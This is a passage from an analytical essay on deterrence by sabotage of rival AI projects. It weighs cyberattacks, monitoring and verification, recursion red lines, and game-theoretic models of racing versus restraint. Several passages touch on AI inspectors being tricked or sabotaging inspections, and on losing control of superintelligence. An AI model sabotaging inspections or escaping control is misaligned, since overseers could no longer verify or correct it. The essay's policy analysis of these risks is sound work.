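This objection is serious for a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker for a plan to interrupt one project, because the attacker may not need to hit hundreds of targets. Suppose a country spreads its computing power evenly over 100 sites and an attacker destroys ten of them. With *g* at six, the formula gives a delay of about three weeks. If those ten sites instead held 80% of the computing power, the delay would be about 11 months. Delaney describes computing power as currently very centralised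 and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, so the second case may be closer to the truth.

A developer that expects an attack can make its project harder to sabotage by splitting the training of one model between several sites. This distributed training is usually less efficient, because chips exchange data more slowly over long distances. But *Against racing to AGI* predicts that progress in distributed training, together with better chips and algorithms, will eventually let developers move beyond today's frontier without big datacentres.

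Spreading a project across several datacentres would be quicker than building one underground if the developer could use existing sites. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and export controls make lost ones difficult to replace. It would therefore find dispersal harder, and an equally successful attack would probably delay it for longer.

### AI hackers on both sides

AI is making it cheaper to break into computer networks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model finished it until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At $10 per million tokens, for example, an attempt using 30 million would cost $300, and a government could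 afford thousands of them. AISI warns that tests with a fixed token budget can understate what a model can do, because models run out of tokens first on the longest tasks.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, but an attacker needs only one remaining flaw to get in. An attacker trying to destroy a rival's nuclear launchers in one strike had to hit every one of them, whereas here it is the defender who has to catch everything. If a datacentre's systems contain 100 serious flaws and the defender has a 99% chance of fixing each one in time, there is still about a 63% chance that at least one remains. The attacker might need several more to do lasting damage.

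Defenders have an advantage because they can inspect and change all their own code. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that frontier projects might use so many AIs to fix bugs that even another state's top-priority operation would struggle to get in. But a company that rushes to let thousands of AI agents write and run its software may not notice when an outsider has tampered with it.

The side with better AI will probably gain most from this, which is a problem for MAIM. The best American models did far better than China's Kimi K3 in government tests of hacking ability, so the United States can probably sabotage a Chinese project more easily than China can sabotage an American one. But because the United States is ahead, China would have the greater need to stop its rival. A recursion would make the problem worse, since the leader's AIs would get better at defending the project as it became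 more dangerous.

*Against racing to AGI* gives an example of what could go wrong if missile strikes were the only threat states had left. A government believes that its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular datacentre. The government is wrong, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work, but it considers firing missiles at the site and so risks nuclear war.

Cyberattacks could prove inadequate for a frightened state well before AI projects became impossible to hack. The state might lack the hackers it needed, or its attacks might do too little damage to the project that worried it most. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

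## Can states see the danger coming and agree where the line is?

A state that threatens sabotage has to know roughly how advanced its rival's AI project is, tell the rival what it must not do, and check whether the rival is complying. It could do one of these and still fail at the others. For example, China might know exactly what OpenAI was doing but not be sure the work was dangerous enough to justify an attack. Or Washington and Beijing might agree on a limit but have no way to check whether the other was keeping to it.

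### Watching a rival's progress

Computing power, chips and datacentres are the easiest things to watch, since satellites can photograph large buildings and trade data give some idea of how many chips a country has bought. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest tracking what AI developers' scientists are working on, and think most companies would be easy to spy on because a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office chat program could be enough.

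In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argued in August 2025 that hardware signals are a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. If China stockpiled advanced chips, American analysts might conclude that it was making rapid progress when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Analysts can also miss progress that requires less hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and equipment than leading American models, partly through better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

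Arnold therefore wants governments to watch for new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data too. These may be better signs of progress, but they are much harder to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight such chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

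Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, however, so developers need far more chips to find out which ones are worth using. An intelligence recursion would probably need even more, because thousands of AIs would be working at once. A government might therefore miss the idea that made a recursion possible but still notice the data center running it. It would have difficulty telling that data center from one running ordinary AI services.

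Even a good signal can arrive too late. Arnold expects progress to come in spurts, and a company might use a breakthrough, or lose control of it, before foreign analysts understood what had happened. The analysts would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree, and several more in allied countries.

China can probably spy on American AI projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American companies have lax security and an open society puts more limits on counterintelligence. American agencies can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but they will find it harder to get inside companies with close ties to the Chinese state. China's advantage in spying partly offsets the American advantage in hacking, though China may still be less able to sabotage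 the leading American projects.

Spying on a lab to gauge its progress creates suspicion, because an agent who can read the lab's code can also copy it, and the lab's government can't easily tell which the agent came to do. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or spread false reports that it is behind. American companies often have an incentive to exaggerate their progress, because they need to impress investors. Public statements can therefore lead an analyst to underestimate or overestimate a project.

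### Missed projects and false alarms

Arnold divides the resulting mistakes into false negatives and false positives. In his example of a false negative, American spies fail to notice a powerful new architecture in China, and China gets superintelligence first. In a false positive, a government mistakes ordinary work for a bid for dominance and may sabotage a harmless project. He thinks either mistake could threaten a country's survival.

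Without better information, a government can miss fewer dangerous projects only by raising more false alarms, and vice versa. If it fears domination by a rival above all, it will treat even weak evidence as a sign of danger. If dangerous projects are rare, most of its alarms will then be false.

Suppose a rival country runs 1,000 large AI projects over several years, and ten of them are secret recursions. An intelligence agency detects 90% of the recursions and wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless projects, which would be an impressive record. It raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so about 85% of its alarms are wrong. For even half of its alarms to be right, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of the harmless projects.

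A second source of evidence would greatly reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, and the agency raised an alarm only when both agreed, the agency would raise about eight correct alarms and two or three false ones. But it would miss 19% of the recursions instead of 10%. In practice, the sources would seldom be independent, because a rival's good disguise or a rumour among its engineers could mislead both.

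The result also depends on how common recursions are. If 100 of the 1,000 projects were recursions, only a third of the alarms from a single source would be false. Alarms should therefore become more trustworthy as recursion becomes practical, although every alarm raised before anyone can do it is false.

A frightened government may act on an alarm that has only a 15% chance of being right. In the earlier example, covert sabotage was worthwhile if the chance of domination was above 5%, while a missile strike needed a chance above 50%. A government using these thresholds would reject the missile strike but might well order the sabotage, and most of the projects it sabotaged would be harmless.

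### Is the uncertain period the most dangerous?

In a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, while states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises, including over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Spies could at least count missiles, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it is largely contained in code, data and private computer clusters.

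Kreps concludes that reaching AGI faster might be safer, as long as governments could track progress through published test results, estimates of computing power and similar signs. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions, since many crises result from misreadings.

Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. She assumes moderate transparency, but states that feared sabotage would have a reason to become less open, and faster progress would leave analysts less time to understand what they saw. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the collection, thinks the pace itself is the danger because it leads companies to cut corners. He notes that they now often give outsiders only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months.

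Kreps's argument also works best if all the major powers get AGI at about the same time. If one state gets it well before the others, its rivals may be less uncertain about its capabilities but have much more to fear from them.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states treat an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research fully autonomously, as the act that triggers sabotage. Today's research, in which AIs assist people, would not count. A recursion is a sensible trigger because it could lead to both dominance and loss of control, and because most uses of AI don't involve it.

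In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis sets three conditions for a good red line. A state must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, rivals must be able to monitor it, and governments must be able to explain it clearly. He thinks recursion is a poor choice, mainly because it comes so late. A company whose AIs can develop software on their own already has most of what it needs, and it might get from there to a decisive advantage very quickly, leaving rivals little time to notice the change and respond.

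Estimates vary widely on how much time rivals would have. Hendrycks wrote on X that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis objected that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja took him to mean days or weeks, and replied that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time.

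These are forecasts, since nobody has yet run a full recursion. But even several months may leave a rival little time to act. Suppose the rival needs two months to become confident that a recursion has begun and another month to decide what to do and carry out the sabotage. If the recursion makes research ten times as fast, the leader will have made 30 months of ordinary progress by then. The rival still has nine months to spare if the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, but none if it takes three months. Progress might also be so slow, as Delaney points out, that nobody gains a decisive advantage, in which case there is much less reason to attack.

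States could draw the line earlier. Barnett and Scher give the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. Abecassis sees several problems with such lines. AI tends to improve at many things at once, so a model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after its main training. A company might therefore cross the line by accident.

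A limit on computing power would be easier to measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify international AI agreements, describes such a limit as a threshold above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to check all computing power above it. But the right number would keep changing. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. States would have to keep renegotiating the limit or accept that it offered less protection each year.

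### Advance by small steps

A state can also approach a red line in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis notes that it is a familiar problem in deterring aggression against Ukraine and Taiwan. Delaney suggests that the United States could increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs gradually, so that China never sees a clear jump.

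AI companies may do much the same without meaning to. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. That is a large change in seven months, but it averages only about three percentage points a month. It would be hard to point to any one month as the start of something that justified an attack.

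Automation also advances unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A lab could automate one kind of work almost completely while people still did most of another.

A rough calculation suggests that full autonomy is a poor place to draw the line. Suppose AIs do a share *a* of the research work in almost no time and people do the rest at the old pace. Research then goes

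1/(1 − *a*)

times as fast. It doubles in speed when AIs do half of the work, and is ten times as fast when they do 90%. The tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate a recursion could therefore arrive while people still did a tenth of the research. This ignores other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips, and OpenAI's 46% isn't a value of *a*, because it covers only certain tasks that researchers gave to agents. But a company could stay on the permitted side of the line and still make most of the gains that frightened its rivals. It might even keep a few employees to approve each step, and say truthfully that its research was not fully autonomous.

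Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line needn't be exact. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable", they note, and people still adjust their behaviour. Delaney adds that no exact rule sets out what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew there would be no response. Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection points out that a precise line can even help an opponent by showing it how close it can safely go, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away.

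These are good reasons to think that deterrence can survive some ambiguity. But when a jet enters NATO airspace, both governments can usually see where it is, and the uncertainty is about how NATO will respond. With AI research, the rivals may disagree about what has happened. China might believe that American research was 90% automated when it was 50%, and the Americans might not know that China believed this. The Americans would then have no reason to expect an attack, so the threat could not make them more careful.

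States might do better to track several measurable signs, such as how much research AI agents complete unaided, how many chips a lab devotes to them, and how often their results go unreviewed by people. None of these would be conclusive alone, but a sharp rise in all of them would be a good reason to ask questions. Rivals would need access to the figures, though. OpenAI published its own voluntarily and could stop at any time.

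### Checking compliance

Abecassis argues that demanding inspections under threat of sabotage is circular, because a state can't make a credible threat without a line it can monitor, and it can't monitor the line without inspections. He thinks a state might have to threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI to get inspectors in. The plan isn't entirely circular, since espionage might provide enough evidence to justify demanding an inspection, even if not enough to justify an attack. But a rival that had kept its work secret would be the least likely to agree to inspections.

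Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look so alike that a government can pass off military work as civilian, and inspectors can tell the difference only by examining it closely. But AI is part of so much of the economy and the armed forces that such an inspection would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about a country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the security costs of inspection outweigh the benefits of restraint, whatever the political conditions.

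This is a stronger objection to a ban on military AI than to a ban on recursion. Inspectors looking for a recursion wouldn't need to know whether a drone model was meant for farms or battlefields. But they would have to learn something about how leading companies do their research, which is what those companies most want to hide.

Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has a comparable way to establish what harm an AI system might do. The most practical methods start with chips, which are physical objects.

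A location check estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that a network of these servers would cost only $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

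The method works only once somebody has installed a chip and connected it to a network, and a determined owner may be able to distort the timing. It is also more useful for catching smugglers than for reassuring rivals, because checks on American exports would not cover chips that China made for itself or chips that never left the United States. A chip's location also would not show whether it was running a recursion.

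Inspectors can visit a datacentre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with official records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", and Avellar and Grunewald consider them highly effective, though expensive and intrusive. But in a 2026 case, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of staging dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work.

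A visit also shows only what is there on the day. The most demanding audits would add continuous monitoring to catch deliberate deception, but this is not yet feasible. Counting the working chips doesn't show what they are computing.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed AI inspectors to answer that question without giving away secrets. The idea was speculative in March 2025, but in June 2026 Scher noted that companies already used AI tools to review code for bugs and security flaws, and thought some could be adapted to look for forbidden research.

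Making a rival believe the AI's findings is harder. Inspectors would have to know that the AI had seen all the relevant code every time, that nobody had tricked it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection. China would hardly trust an AI inspector built in America, or America one built in China. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides could check the record later. This could make it harder to show inspectors one program while running another, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

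All these methods also depend on knowing where to look. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, international inspectors relied heavily on visits to particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared datacentres, which is probably true of the largest. Scher expects secret AI projects to be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because they leave few physical traces apart from datacentres and chips, and the research needs relatively few chips. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. This right might serve as a model for AI, but no member has ever used it.

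Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects, and suggests offering them money and asylum for their families. Only some tens of thousands of people probably have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a government that assembled a large team in secret would have to keep many of them quiet. Secrecy would be easier in a recursion, because AIs would do the research and far fewer people would know about it.

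## Does the threat reward striking first?

A government that suspects its rival of running a secret recursion must weigh the risk of attacking by mistake against the risk of attacking too late. Striking first is the better choice when the second risk is greater, and that depends mainly on how quickly the project is becoming harder to sabotage.

### A worked example

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not taken from a published paper. Let *q* be the probability that the rival's project is dangerous, meaning that it will let the rival dominate unless someone stops it. The government loses *L* if the rival dominates. If the government sabotages the project, it loses *W*, including any losses from retaliation, and stops the project with probability *s*.

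If the government strikes now, it pays *W* whatever the project turns out to be, and it prevents domination with probability *qs*. Compared with never attacking, striking now is worth

*qsL* − *W*.

If it waits until it knows whether the project is dangerous, it pays *W* only when it has to attack. By then the chance of success may have fallen to *s*′. Waiting is therefore worth

*q*(*s*′*L* − *W*),

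or zero if *s*′*L* is less than *W*, because the government would then do better not to attack at all.

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *W* is 8. Striking now is worth 2. Waiting is worth 8.4 if *s*′ stays at 0.5, since four times out of five the government will discover that it has no need to attack. But if *s*′ falls to 0.15, waiting is worth only 1.4, so striking now is better. The two choices are equally good when *s*′ is 0.18.

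In general, if an immediate attack is worth making at all, it beats waiting when

*s* − *s*′ > *W*(1 − *q*)/(*qL*).

The right-hand side is how far the chance of success can fall before a government stops waiting. Here it is 32 percentage points. If a quieter method of sabotage cut *W* from 8 to 2, the limit would be only 8 points. Deniable sabotage with a low *W* is probably less likely to start a war each time somebody uses it, but it also gives a government less reason to wait.

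If the project is very hard to sabotage from the start, with *s* at 0.05, an immediate attack is worth −7. Even if the government knew that the project was dangerous, sabotage would prevent a loss of 5 on average and cause a loss of 8, so no strike is worthwhile. Mazarr, who doubts that either superpower could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, would presumably consider this case close to reality.

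So a government has reason to wait if a rival's project will stay vulnerable or is already fully protected, and reason to attack early if the project is moving from the first state to the second. Barnett and Scher write that a stable standoff requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capability for sabotage, and that states could increase both. The example shows that the capability also has to last, because a government that can sabotage a project this year but not next year is more dangerous than one that never could.

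Complete protection makes sabotage pointless, but the government still faces a one-in-five chance of losing 100 and may look for another way to stop its rival. Suppose missiles would destroy even a hardened project with probability 0.6, but using them would lose the government 40. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 4, which is better than quiet sabotage now. The missile option removes the reason to sabotage early, but it leaves a one-in-five chance of a missile strike. If a strike would lose the government more than 50, early sabotage is better again. *Against racing to AGI* is right to call a standoff that rests on missiles alone dangerous, though in this example the danger comes later and is much more violent.

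Waiting is also less valuable if the government never learns for certain whether a project is dangerous. Suppose it will get an alarm for 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones, and will attack whenever it gets one. The break-even value of *s*′ rises only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21. With much poorer intelligence, which catches 70% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, it rises to 0.36. Bad intelligence therefore leads governments to attack the wrong projects and also gives them less reason to wait for more information.

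### How fear of an attack can bring one on

In Schelling's nuclear example, each side gains by going first because it may destroy the forces that would otherwise attack it. Sabotaging a datacentre usually gives no such protection, since the rival's hackers and missiles are somewhere else. Under MAIM, a government mostly wants to attack before the project is out of reach, and cares less about attacking before its rival does. This would change if the rival's best hackers were AIs running in that datacentre.

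Fear of attack can still reinforce itself, because a state that expects an attack will try to protect its project. Suppose the owner of a harmless project thinks its rival will attack early with probability *f*. Successful sabotage would reduce the owner's payoff by 40. Hardening the project would reduce the payoff by 3, but would cut an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.15. If the rival then attacks, hardening lowers the owner's expected loss by 0.35 × 40 = 14, so it is worthwhile when *f* is above 3/14, or about 21%.

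The rival had meant to wait, because waiting was worth 8.4 and striking only 2. When it sees the work begin, it expects *s*′ to fall to 0.15, so it prefers to strike before the owner finishes. The owner's attempt to prevent an attack has caused one that neither government wanted. If the owner had done nothing, the rival would eventually have learned that the project was harmless and left it alone.

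An owner that understood all this would leave its project exposed unless it thought it could harden the project in secret. But a rival that knows it might miss such work can't assume that the project is as vulnerable as it looks, or that it will still be vulnerable next month.

Hardening may also change what the rival believes about the project. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as evidence of hostile intent when the owner has also refused to negotiate. If hardening raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.3, an immediate attack is worth 7 instead of 2, and attacking beats waiting once *s*′ falls below 0.31. Hardening then gives the rival two reasons to hurry. Burying a large datacentre takes years, so the rival could be under this pressure for a long time.

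### When would a state race in the first place?

In the example, the government takes *q* as given, but *q* depends on what its rival has chosen to do. If rivals seldom make dangerous bids, *q* is low and attacking on suspicion isn't worthwhile. At a *q* of 0.1, for instance, an immediate attack is worth −3. Most of the published game theory is about this earlier choice between racing and restraint.

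*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries. Each chooses whether to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, each loses *c* because the risk of catastrophe is greater. If both move at the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

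If both stay at the baseline, each expects (*A* + *B*)/2. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. It therefore gains by accelerating against a patient rival when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, this product is 12. If its rival has already accelerated, a country will incur *c* whatever it does, so it always gains 12 by accelerating too.

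With *c* at 10, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country ends up with 60 when both could have had 70. With *c* at 15, accelerating is better only if the rival also accelerates. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both countries wait and one in which both race. Both prefer the outcome in which they wait, but each will wait only if it believes the other will too.

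Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace at the start and stick to it through many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. The countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *d* be how much more a country earns per round by staying patient than by accelerating alone. Mutual patience is then stable if

*d* > [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*](1 − *p*)/*p*.

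With *c* at 10, the term in square brackets is 2. When AGI is distant and *p* is 0.9, a *d* of just over 0.2 is enough. When AGI is close and *p* is 0.1, *d* has to be above 18. A truce that holds easily while AGI looks far away can therefore collapse as AGI gets closer. But if governments come to think that the shared risk is larger than the prize, the term in brackets is negative, and patience becomes easier to sustain as AGI approaches.

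This model leaves out sabotage, but a simple version of the threat can be added. Suppose sabotage has a probability *s* of removing a lone racer's head start and restoring even odds. The racer's expected advantage is then 12(1 − *s*). With *c* at 10, patience becomes a stable outcome once *s* exceeds one sixth. This is the best case for MAIM. The threat changes the choice even though sabotage is far from certain to work, and neither state has to carry it out. But the calculation assumes that states will sabotage only racers.

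### Is it a dilemma or a problem of trust?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), written shortly before the MAIM paper, Katzke and Futerman argue against an American race to superintelligence. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that on these assumptions a race is far too dangerous, because rivals might go to war to stop it, the winner might lose control of the superintelligence, and whoever did control it could end democracy at home.

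Katzke and Futerman represent the choice as a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game described above. Each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read by the usual convention, has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but the argument only works in this order.) If *r* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*r* for restraint and 1 + *r* for racing, so restraint is better when *r* is above one ninth. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

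In a second, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which would be as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint, rather than 11%.

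The difference arises because the payoff table includes the danger of war and the loss of democracy, which make racing look bad even for the winner, while the second example leaves both out. The second example also gives the United States no reward for mutual restraint beyond survival. Whether rough verification is enough therefore depends on how much harm a government expects to suffer even if it wins the race.

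*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would give the leading state a decisive military advantage. Rivals couldn't deter a state with that advantage, so they would have to attack before its project was complete. A state might race without much risk of war if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it could keep the work secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race.

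That last exception fits awkwardly with the finding in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A close competition may therefore give each state less reason to attack its rival but more reason to cut corners.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to pause or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe for a state that races. They find four possible situations, depending on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether anybody can build superintelligence: both states pause, both race, each pauses if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. In the last situation, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe.

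In a simplified version, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85% chance of winning the prize and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it does better to pause only if the catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the prize is good. If the loser gets 0.3 because it shares some of the benefits, that threshold falls to about 1.3 times. A winner that could credibly promise to share would therefore reduce the temptation to race, without any threat of sabotage.

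The threat would be most useful in the fourth situation. The leader has chosen to pause, so it needs some way to restrain the state behind it, and in most cases it also has the better means of sabotage. Here the leader would threaten the laggard, the reverse of the usual account.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude that mutual restraint in frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later, they argue that states can limit frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. The case for restraint needs both claims, because even in a trust dilemma, where mutual restraint is best for both states, a state that expects its rival to cheat will race.

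Their conclusion is compatible with the RAND model if a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. Abraham and colleagues assume that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and acknowledge that changing this would change the game. Suppose the first racer adds 15 to everyone's expected losses and the second adds another 15. Accelerating still gains a country only 12, which is less than the 15 it adds to its own expected losses, so it should stay patient whatever its rival does. Mutual restraint then no longer depends on trust.

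### Why one model ends in mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a gloomier result. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma played once by the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Because this is a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains from sabotaging its rival even when the rival is cooperating. Holding back therefore doesn't spare a state from attack, and deterrence can't work. MAIM instead requires that a state gain from sabotaging a dangerous project but not a harmless one.

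The same point applies to the worked example, where *W*, the government's loss from attacking a harmless project, was set at 8. If the government gains from a rival's setback, perhaps because its own companies win the rival's customers, *W* is negative. Waiting then has no advantage, because even an attack on a harmless project benefits the government. Retaliation, lost trade and the risk of escalation keep *W* positive. Covert sabotage reduces all three, so the covert methods at the bottom of the escalation ladder may be the hardest to confine to dangerous projects.

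Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, because repetition often helps people cooperate. If players value the future enough and don't know when the game will end, fear of later punishment can keep them cooperating. But that requires the victim of cheating to be able to punish it later, and a state that has just lost a race for a wonder weapon may not be able to.

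His last extension adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals. These could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Even the most pessimistic of these models gives a more hopeful result when it includes enough shared danger. The results of Katzke and Futerman and of Roussel and colleagues also depend on shared danger.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from two assumptions. The first is how the prize for winning compares with the harm from a catastrophe. States race in models where the winner gets a large private prize and catastrophe matters little, but restraint is at least possible in models where a catastrophe would hurt both states more than either could gain by winning. The second assumption is what states can do to each other. If they can only race or pause, the worst outcome is a mutual race. If they can also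 gain from attacking a peaceful rival, one may attack the other even after both have stopped racing.

The mathematics can't show how governments see the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors, but the paper also cites a supporting Reuters/Ipsos poll. In any case, public opinion is weak evidence of what a president or a general secretary would do when told that a rival was months ahead.

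### Does MAIM cause the incentive or only describe it?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for much of the instability that critics attribute to MAIM. The worked example partly supports them. The probability that a project is dangerous, *q*, and the harm from domination, *L*, come from the race. If both are high and a rival's project is moving out of reach, a government has a reason to attack early even without MAIM. But *s*, *s*′ and *W* depend partly on how governments prepare for sabotage, and MAIM includes advice about all three. In the table, *q* stays at 0.2 and *L* at 100, and only the other values change.

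| Situation | *s* | *s*′ | *W* | Strike now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little ability to sabotage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8 | −7 | 0 | Never attack |
| Some ability, rival hardening | 0.5 | 0.15 | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | Strike now |
| Better and cheaper sabotage, rival still hardening | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | Strike now |
| Better and cheaper sabotage, rival stays vulnerable | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 | 10 | 13.2 | Wait |

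Hendrycks and Khoja in effect compare the second row with the last. In that comparison, states already have some ability to sabotage one another and some reason to hurry, and MAIM leads them to wait. A critic could compare the first row with the third. Here states can do little to one another's projects until they follow the advice to build up their ability to launch cyberattacks, which gives them a reason to attack early. Both comparisons are correct, but they assume different things about what the world would be like without MAIM, which the model takes as an input.

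The table does count against one of their stronger claims, that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. In the first row, a rational government never attacks, even without an agreement with its rival. A government facing a project that would stay vulnerable would also wait for evidence, with or without an agreement.

The third row is the most worrying for MAIM, because better and cheaper sabotage increases the advantage of striking now over waiting from 0.6 to 4.8. Adopting only part of MAIM could therefore be worse than adopting none of it. Expanding cyber forces encourages early strikes, but it is also the easier part, because governments can do it on their own. They need a rival's cooperation to stop it hardening its projects, and probably to inspect them.

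Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change so that governments can easily justify disrupting a rival's bid for superintelligence. This would make the threat more credible, since a government is more likely to carry out an attack that its public and allies accept. But it would also lower *W*, so a government would lose less by attacking a project that turned out to be harmless.

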